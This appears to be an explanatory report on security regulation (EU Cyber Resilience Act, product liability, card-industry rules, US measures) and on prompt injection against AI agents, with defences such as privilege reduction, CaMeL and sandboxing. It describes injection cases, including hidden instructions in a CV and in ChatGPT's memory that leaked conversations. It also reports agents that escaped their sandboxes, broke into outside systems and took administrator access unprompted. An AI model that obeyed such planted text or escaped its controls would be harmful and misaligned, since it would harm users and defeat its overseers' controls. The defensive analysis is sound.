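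The main duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026), products will have to reach the market with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Makers will have to track their products' components and provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. Most makers may assess their own products, but independent bodies must check higher-risk ones such as firewalls. The fine of 2.5% of worldwide turnover exceeds €15 million for companies with turnover above €600 million.

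These duties, if authorities enforce them, will outlaw much of what Sistany described. The hypothetical company that confirmed 100 flaws and shipped its product with 40 of them could not legally sell it in the EU if any of the 40 were exploitable. A ban on known flaws might tempt companies to stop looking, but the Act also requires regular testing.

In July 2026 the European Commission drafted an amendment that would give standards bodies two more months to finish the technical standards due that year, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The draft would not change the Act's own deadlines. The Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* timeline lists more standards as due on 30 October 2027, so a maker that waits for them will have six weeks to comply.

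A deeper objection is that the CRA regulates how a company works rather than how secure its product is. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues that this approach can cope with the many flaws AI finds, because a company can document why it fixed some before others. But he thinks certification will fail, because AI attackers can change the danger to a product after it has passed. He works for Alias Robotics, which builds AI for security testing, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His conclusion also seems too strong, because the CRA requires makers to keep fixing flaws after the sale. But he is right that a mark on the box is weak evidence of the product's security a year later.

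The new Product Liability Directive comes closer to changing who pays. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It counts software as a product, even when the software runs on a company's servers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A missing security update can make a product defective, and the maker remains liable even if an attacker contributed to the damage.

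The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses or damage to a business. A family whose photographs disappear in an attack could claim the cost of recovering them, but the owner of an online shop that a botnet knocked offline could not claim for lost sales. Most people other than the buyers who are harmed by insecure cameras will therefore still have no claim against the makers.

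### What happened when card companies changed who pays

Payment-card companies imposed security rules without needing a law. In 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other card networks agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which binds a merchant through its contract with the bank that handles its card payments. The merchant must change default passwords and, under the current version, install critical patches within a month. After a breach, a network can charge the bank, which usually passes the cost to the merchant.

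Many companies follow these rules only for the audit. Verizon, which audits merchants, found that 55% of the organisations it checked between annual assessments in 2016 still met every requirement, and 28% did in 2019. Albert Gonzalez's group stole card numbers from the processor Heartland in 2008, the same year Heartland passed an assessment.

A Visa executive said in 2009 that no breached company had turned out to be compliant with the card industry's security standard at the time of its breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because investigators search for lapses only after something has gone wrong. If 72% of companies have a lapse at any moment, as in 2019, then 72% of breached companies would fail the check even if the standard did nothing.

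The networks had more success when they changed who paid for fraud. Criminals could easily copy a card's magnetic stripe. Chips solved this, but few American shops had bought terminals that could read them. The bank that issued a card usually paid for counterfeit fraud in shops. From October 2015, the cost fell on the bank or the shop, whichever had not adopted chips. Visa counted 392,000 merchant locations accepting chips in September 2015 and 3.7 million four years later. By March 2019, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at merchants that had upgraded.

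These are Visa's figures, and many criminals moved to online purchases, where the chip does not help. Even so, most shops stopped relying on a known weakness within a few years of having to pay for the resulting fraud, as Anderson's argument predicts. This supports the prediction better than any of the laws do, but the rule came from a private contract, the networks could impose it on every shop at once, and a working replacement was already on sale.

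### Labels, pledges and deadlines in the United States

US law makes manufacturers pay damages for exploding cars and faulty table saws, which gives them a strong reason to design safe products. Nathan Simington, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), contrasted this with hacked smart-home devices in *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington* (2024). The government's March 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making software companies liable for insecure products, but Congress did not pass such a law.

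Simington was supporting a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, which he thought could open "a new era for American cybersecurity policy". More than two and a half years later, no product carries it. UL, the company leading the scheme, withdrew in December 2025, partly because the FCC's chairman was worried about UL's ties to China. In April the commission chose a replacement, the ioXt Alliance, which FCC (2026) describes as an independent non-profit. The FCC is now collecting comments on basic matters such as the label's design and what to do about products that break the rules (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*).

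The FCC hopes to see labels on products in 2027. It has refused to protect participating companies from lawsuits, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*. A maker that advertises its security therefore takes on a legal risk that a competitor making no security claims avoids. This should discourage false claims, but it may also keep careful makers out of the program. The label could reduce the problem Akerlof described, but only if enough makers join for buyers to notice when a product lacks it.

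CISA tried a voluntary pledge instead of a legal requirement. In May 2024, 68 software companies signed its Secure by Design pledge, and more than 200 others joined later. They agreed to work for a year on seven goals, including reducing default passwords and at least one common type of flaw. The pledge has no penalties, and the results are hard to compare because each company chooses how to report its progress. Fortinet was among the first to sign, and in 2025 CISA listed the SQL injection flaw in Fortinet's FortiWeb firewall as exploited.

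CISA can give orders to federal civilian agencies, and those orders have produced better evidence. In November 2021 it began setting a deadline for fixing each flaw on that list, initially two weeks for recent ones. In 2023 it reported that the share of listed flaws that agencies left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security from outside, found in 2024 that federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines. It also found that organisations in general took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix others.

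Other organisations are a useful comparison because they could read the same list but did not have to follow it. Agencies may differ in other ways, and listed flaws are more dangerous and better known than most, so the deadlines probably do not explain the whole difference. The deadlines also require customers to patch faster but give makers no reason to ship fewer flaws. Even the median of 87 days that Moody's reported in 2026 is far too slow when most exploitation starts within a week.

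### Small makers, volunteers and distant sellers

Security rules cost small companies more per product. The invented brand from earlier sells 50,000 cameras at a profit of $2 each. If it needs one $40,000 fix a year for five years, updates will cost $200,000, or $4 a camera, which is twice its profit. It could raise its price, leave the market, or press the chip maker to write each fix once for all 20 brands that use the same software. Spread over 1 million cameras, the $200,000 would come to 20 cents each.

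The last outcome would be a real improvement because the company best placed to make the repair would be responsible for it. But a rule could also drive out careful small makers while large ones absorb the cost. The CRA partly addresses this by exempting the smallest firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. In July 2026 the Commission published practical guidance for businesses of all sizes, according to Willkie's *European Commission issues guidance to help businesses comply with the CRA* (2026).

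Open-source developers feared that the CRA would treat them as manufacturers. The final version exempts volunteers who publish code without selling it, and creates lighter duties for "stewards", such as foundations that support a project used in commercial products. Stewards must report exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in development, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Authorities cannot fine stewards. A company that builds a product on open-source code is responsible for the whole product, and must report any flaws it finds in that code to the maintainers, along with any fix it has written. The fixes should help maintainers who now receive far more reports than patches.

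The sellers most in need of regulation may be the hardest to reach. The infected TV boxes behind Kimwolf often came from obscure brands that sold through online marketplaces. The CRA requires importers and distributors to check products, and authorities can remove bad ones from sale, but a person who orders a box directly from abroad may have no importer to hold responsible. When the maker is outside the EU, the Product Liability Directive lets victims claim against an importer, a warehouse company or, in some cases, the marketplace. This liability gives marketplaces a reason to examine their sellers, but only where an injured consumer can trace the harm to a particular device.

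### Which rules cover AI agents?

The UK and California laws cover physical devices, so they apply to a smart speaker with a built-in agent but not to a downloaded agent. How the EU's rules apply depends on how people get the agent.

| Rule | Agent installed on the user's computer | Agent on its maker's servers |
|---|---|---|
| UK and California device laws | No | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, if someone sells it commercially | Probably, if it comes with an app; probably not, if people use it only through a website |
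| Product Liability Directive | Yes, except free non-commercial software | Yes |
| US federal patch deadlines | Yes, if an agency uses it and CISA lists a flaw | Rarely, because the maker installs the fix |

Companies that sell products built on OpenClaw would have a manufacturer's duties under the CRA. A foundation supporting OpenClaw itself would probably be a steward, and a hobbyist who publishes a free skill would have no duties. The riskiest parts of that system could therefore remain outside the law.

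The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is also hard to apply to agents. OpenAI has publicly called prompt injection an unsolved problem, so a literal reading would prohibit EU sales of any agent that reads email after December 2027. Authorities are unlikely to apply the ban that strictly, because the Act ties this requirement to the maker's own risk assessment. They are more likely to ask whether the maker limited what a hijacked agent could do, but no authority or court has settled this.

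The CRA requires makers to report attacks on a product and incidents that damage the product's own security. If an agent broke into somebody else's system on its own initiative, as OpenAI's did with the Australian Medicare portal, its maker might have nothing to report under the CRA. The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. Since August 2025, it has required companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission.

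The AI Act also sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a high-risk product that meets the CRA's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The paper also notes that the CRA's standards programme has no standard specifically for AI. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved changes that postponed duties for high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes mostly provided more time without fixing the Act, which she thinks demands too much of high-risk systems.

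The Product Liability Directive would produce odd results if the 2026 incidents happened again in Europe. A user whose agent deleted personal emails might recover the cost of restoring them. A company whose agent wiped its database could not use the directive and would depend on its contract with the agent's maker. A person whose agent sent money to a thief could not use the directive either, because that loss is purely financial.

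In the United States, work on agents has so far produced voluntary guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes widely used technical standards, asked for public advice on securing agents in January 2026 and started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. Its cybersecurity centre also proposed ways for agents to identify themselves and receive access rights. An agent with its own account would have only the rights that somebody chose to give it, unlike an agent connected through Maria's account. NIST cannot compel companies to adopt this design, but their customers could require it in contracts, as the card networks did with shops.

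## Can prompt injection be fixed the way SQL injection was?

David C, of the UK's NCSC, thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a cure like the one for SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because they set the database command before any input arrives. Many web programmers expect a similar cure for prompt injection because both attacks happen when a system mixes its own instructions with somebody else's text. David C wrote his December 2025 post to warn them against this comparison.

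### A CV with hidden instructions

David C gives the example of a tool for recruiters. The developer instructs a language model to score a CV against the job's requirements, and the text of the CV follows in the same prompt. One candidate has added a line that human readers won't notice, telling the tool to approve him for an interview. If the model complies, it has treated part of the CV as an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes text that the system later processes. In a direct attack, the person using the system types the manipulative text.

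Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model receives the developer's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers can put markers around the CV, and AI companies train models to prioritise instructions outside such markers. Both measures make attacks harder, but the model processes the markers, the instruction and the CV in the same way, so the boundary is only as reliable as the training. Blocking known attack phrases helps even less, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

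David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it is acting, but a model can't reliably make that check if it can't reliably tell who wrote which words. He advises developers to assume that an attacker could use every tool the model has, and not to use a language model for the job if they can't accept the worst result.

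For the recruiters' tool, the worst result is an interview for an unsuitable candidate. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC co-wrote with agencies from four other countries, describes a much worse case. For convenience, a company gives its purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

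The NCSC has not softened its position since David C's post. Under the joint guidance published in May, organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. In August the NCSC issued interim advice after several AI models had acted outside their instructions. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it told organisations always to run agents in a sandbox and not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards or on prompts. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

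### How often do attacks succeed now?

David C's argument explains why an attacker can fool a model but not how often attacks succeed. Success rates have dropped sharply in 2026, at least for some companies' models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July, on a benchmark it built with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. TechFeed reports that the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, in which agents write code, use tools or operate a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For Opus 4.8, released two months earlier, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%.

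Results for browser agents are the best evidence against the NCSC's pessimism. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. However, a test of that size can't rule out a small weakness. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of all scenarios, a random set of 129 would still miss every vulnerable one about 5% of the time. Attackers also look for vulnerable scenarios rather than picking them at random.

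Much of this protection comes from the software around the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent with Opus 4.8 succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without the company's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. A developer who builds a browser agent on the same model without those safeguards should not expect the lower rate.

OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses in its models. TechRepublic reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of its indirect attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI used different attacks in different settings, so these figures are not evidence that Claude models are more resistant than OpenAI's.

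Attack success rates against a single model can vary widely with the task, so a buyer needs the figure for the job the agent will do. According to VentureBeat, attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts when it operated a computer through its screen. On another benchmark, LivePI, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against the same model and 29.6% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*).

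Some kinds of resistance also don't improve with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users pasted in themselves. Someone who pastes a supplier's email into the chat to get a summary puts the supplier's words where the user's own words normally go, which creates the confusion that David C described.

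Cheaper models, which companies want to use for agents, are also getting better at resisting prompt injection. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which is designed for quick, repetitive work.

Most of these figures come from companies testing their own products. Outsiders take part, but seldom without the companies. For example, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran a large public competition on indirect prompt injection, include staff from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as well as Gray Swan and the two government institutes.

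### Why a low rate may not be enough

Preventing 99.8% of attacks would be excellent for a spam filter, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, then over n attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 3% after 15 attempts, 18% after 100 and 86% after 1,000. Hostile emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker who wants one particular person's data could make hundreds of attempts. SQL injection against a correctly parameterised query has a success rate of zero, so repeated attempts don't help the attacker.

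The tests show how well the formula works in practice. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and cover especially strong attacks from Gray Swan. The Opus 4.6 figures are for the model operating a computer without extra safeguards.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
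| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overstates the danger every time, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never work in nine scenarios out of ten and work 47% of the time in the tenth. The average success rate is then 4.7%, from which the formula predicts that an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each scenario will succeed in 99% of them, but the attacker would succeed in only 10%.

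An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who repeats the same kind of attempt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, points out that persistent attackers have consistently got past defences that depend on a model's training. A fixed set of attacks can't fully measure the risk from attackers who adapt. The older Gray Swan test that Anthropic used became almost useless because Claude models had learned to resist nearly everything in it.

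Attackers can also send one hostile email to each of many users, as in the earlier example with 10 million, so it doesn't matter if any one person is hard to attack repeatedly.

One response is to limit an attacker's attempts. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failures can give early warning. This works better for a company's private agent than for a public product, since anyone can open an account with a public product and practise on it without the victim noticing.

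### Taking away access when the agent reads a stranger's text

Even if some attacks will always get through, developers can limit the damage they do. System-level defences do this with ordinary code outside the model, which still enforces its restrictions when an injection succeeds. David C recommends a simple version, in which a model processing someone's text has its privileges reduced to that person's. The idea came out of an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

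Suppose Lena asks her assistant to summarise a message from a stranger:

1. The assistant starts with access to her email, calendar and contacts.
2. When it opens the message, a program outside the model records that the text came from a stranger.
3. From then on, the program blocks anything the stranger could not do, such as reading Lena's other messages or sending email in her name.
4. The model can still show Lena a summary.
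5. Her next request starts a fresh session with normal access, and the stranger's text is not in it.

The message may still mislead the model, but the model no longer has any access the stranger could use. The summary could be false, so Lena shouldn't trust it completely. However, an assistant working through a whole inbox in one session would lose its access at the first message from outside.

David C also refers readers to a paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), which describes six design patterns for agents. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences. The most restrictive pattern lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. In another, the agent fixes its whole plan before it reads anything untrusted. A third gives each document to a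 separate model, which can return only a restricted answer.

Giving each document to its own model would suit the recruiters' tool. Each model would read one CV and fill in fixed fields, such as years of experience and qualifications, and ordinary code would calculate the score. Hidden text in one CV could not affect another candidate. This wouldn't eliminate prompt injection, because hidden text could still change the fields for its own candidate, but candidates can already do that by lying about their experience.

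### Planning before reading

Other tasks need several tools, and the agent has to pass information from one to the next. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, designed a system called CaMeL for such tasks. Suppose Lena asks her assistant to forward the plumber's latest invoice to her landlord. CaMeL would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads Lena's request but none of her email. It writes a short program that finds the plumber's latest message, takes the invoice from it, looks up the landlord's address in her contacts and sends the invoice there.
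2. A second model reads the plumber's message and picks out the invoice. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program step by step. It labels each piece of information with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules. One rule might be that an invoice can go only to an address in Lena's own contacts.

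If the plumber's message contains a hidden instruction to send Lena's bank statements to a stranger, the planning model never receives it and the reading model can't act on it. This design is the closest existing equivalent to a parameterised query, because Lena's request fixes the program's structure before any untrusted text arrives.

The protection has gaps that a parameterised query doesn't. Attackers can still influence the information that passes through a fixed plan, so the hidden text might cause the reading model to pick out the wrong invoice. Some tasks also can't have a fixed plan. If Lena asks her assistant to do whatever her manager's latest email requests, the instructions have to come from the email.

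Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as handling email, making bank payments and booking travel. With CaMeL's guarantees, the agent completed 77% of the tasks, about a twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by the same kind of agent without the defence. That loss seems acceptable for a bank's agent. But the test used 2025 models, and the loss could be smaller with current models or larger on open-ended work.

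### Eleven attacks and the rules they broke

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat every model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats the programs it runs. The researchers examined eleven attacks on real products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Claude Code and the coding agents Devin and Cursor, and compared each with five long-established principles of computer security.

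| Principle | Requirement | Attacks that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Private information must not reach places that should not have it | 11 |
| Least privilege | Each part has only the access its task needs | At least 6 |
| Complete mediation | A check covers every request, with no way around it | 3 |
| Protection of trusted parts | Outsiders cannot change what the system trusts | 2 |
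| Allowance for human error | The design expects people to make mistakes | 2 |

In one attack, instructions hidden in a document or website got into the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac app, which was meant to hold the user's own preferences. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. Ending the session after each request would not have helped, because the instructions were in permanent storage. In another case, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly ran one network command without asking. Hidden text in a code file could make it leak secret keys through that command.

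All eleven attacks moved information somewhere it should not have gone, so the principle of secure information flow looks especially valuable for agents. But almost any data theft would breach that principle, and the researchers chose the attacks and matched them to principles afterwards. They did not build and test the defences, so the exercise suggests where to put controls but not how many attacks they would stop.

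### Four agents tested as operating systems

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* tests this more directly, with 16 attacks against OpenClaw and three similar agents: IronClaw, a reimplementation built for security; Nanobot, which has a deliberately small codebase; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's protective wrapper around OpenClaw. The researchers installed each agent on a separate virtual computer, reset it before every test, and used monitoring inside the operating system to check whether a forbidden action had actually happened. They mostly kept the recommended settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of up to three trials.

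| Agent | Successful attacks, out of 16 | Successful sandbox attacks, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 5 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 1 |
| IronClaw | 7 (4 did not apply) | 1 |
| Nanobot | 7 (1 did not apply) | 0 |

The five sandbox attacks tried to overwrite the agent's code or configuration, or to read passwords and other protected information. OpenClaw had no sandbox by default, and all five succeeded against it. NemoClaw is the fairest comparison because it runs OpenClaw inside a wrapper, which blocked four of the attacks. IronClaw and NemoClaw each let one through because of small setup mistakes.

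Sandboxing did little about problems inside the area an agent may legitimately use. Two attacks worked against all four agents: taking data from another user's conversation, and sending messages to people the agent had no reason to contact. The researchers suggest giving each tool a separate working area that contains only the information it needs, as an operating system does for programs. Instead, all four agents put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, which the model reads when deciding what to do.

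The researchers assumed that an attacker could already control the model, so the results don't measure how often a strong model would resist. They mainly used an open-weight model, Qwen 3.5. When they repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, although some needed rewording. The study also did not measure how many useful tasks each agent could do. IronClaw avoided some attacks partly because it had fewer features, so some of its security advantage may come from doing less for its users.

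### Who decides what the agent may do?

An Android app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent gets a new task with each request, stated in ordinary language. If Lena asks her assistant to sort out her travel for Friday, she might want it to compare trains, buy a ticket or cancel a hotel. Code can enforce a precise rule about payments, but somebody has to turn her request into that rule, and the right rule may change as the task proceeds.

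A second model could write the rules or judge each action, but an attacker might fool that one too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites attacks that got past both a model and its guard. The paper proposes translating ordinary language into formal rules that a program can check, but there is no reliable way to prove that the rules match what the user meant.

Rules about the flow of data are also hard to apply precisely. If Lena's assistant reads a medical letter, a work memo and a public web page in the same session, nobody can tell which of them influenced a particular sentence it writes. The cautious solution is to apply the restrictions of all three to everything it writes, but this can soon leave the assistant unable to send anything to anyone. Developers can allow exceptions, such as letting an agent trust signed documentation from a known source, but a signature proves only who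 wrote the text, not that it is safe to follow.

Asking Lena to approve each doubtful action passes the problem to her. Most OpenClaw users avoided these requests by choosing to always allow a type of command. More selective requests should help, and some researchers have combined data labels with planning so that the agent asks less often. Still, when people approve by reflex, this step has the same weakness as the model, a small chance of failure repeated many times.

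Some critics also doubt that outside controls can contain a very capable agent. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions without direction from an outside attacker. This happened during internal training and evaluation, when some of the models' safeguards were off. The agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate between separate sandboxes and reach the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

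*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to badly applied principles. The package service could make requests for the agents that they could not make themselves, so the check on internet access was incomplete. The diagnosis is fair, and closing that route to the internet would have been an ordinary repair. But a company has to find every such route before a capable agent does, and large shared services have many. The NCSC advises several layers of isolation, network access that is off by default, and a way to halt an agent immediately.

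### Do the conditions for a lasting fix hold?

Earlier fixes succeeded when a safe alternative did the same job, one party could make it the default, and using it took other people little effort. How well prompt injection meets these conditions depends on the agent.

| Agent | Safe alternative that works | One party sets the default | Little effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose tool, such as the CV reader | Mostly | No, each developer builds their own | Yes |
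| Personal agent on its maker's servers | Partly | Yes | No, it loses tasks or asks for more approvals |
| Agent on its owner's computer | Partly | Only for new installations | No |

Single-purpose agents have the best prospects of being secured. Their developers know beforehand what the agent must do, so they can fix its plan and remove every tool it doesn't need. But as with early web applications, thousands of companies are writing these agents separately, and many developers won't have heard of the design patterns. Frameworks that separate planning from reading by default could protect those developers from mistakes, as Google's database interfaces did for its programmers.

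Makers of hosted personal agents set the default limits, but each limit makes their product less useful. A company that gave up one task in twelve for better security could lose customers to a rival that didn't. Companies have a strong reason to prefer improving the model, because users don't lose any tasks that way. The results for Opus 5 suggest that this can greatly reduce successful attacks, especially with safeguards around the model. But as long as some attacks succeed, it doesn't offer the guarantee that a parameterised query does, so an agent with broad access to somebody's accounts still needs limits on what those attacks can do.

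Agents like OpenClaw are the hardest case because nobody can change the settings of existing installations for their owners, and many owners chose the program because it can do almost anything on their computers. A better model may protect these owners sooner than a better design, since switching models is much easier for them than configuring a sandbox.
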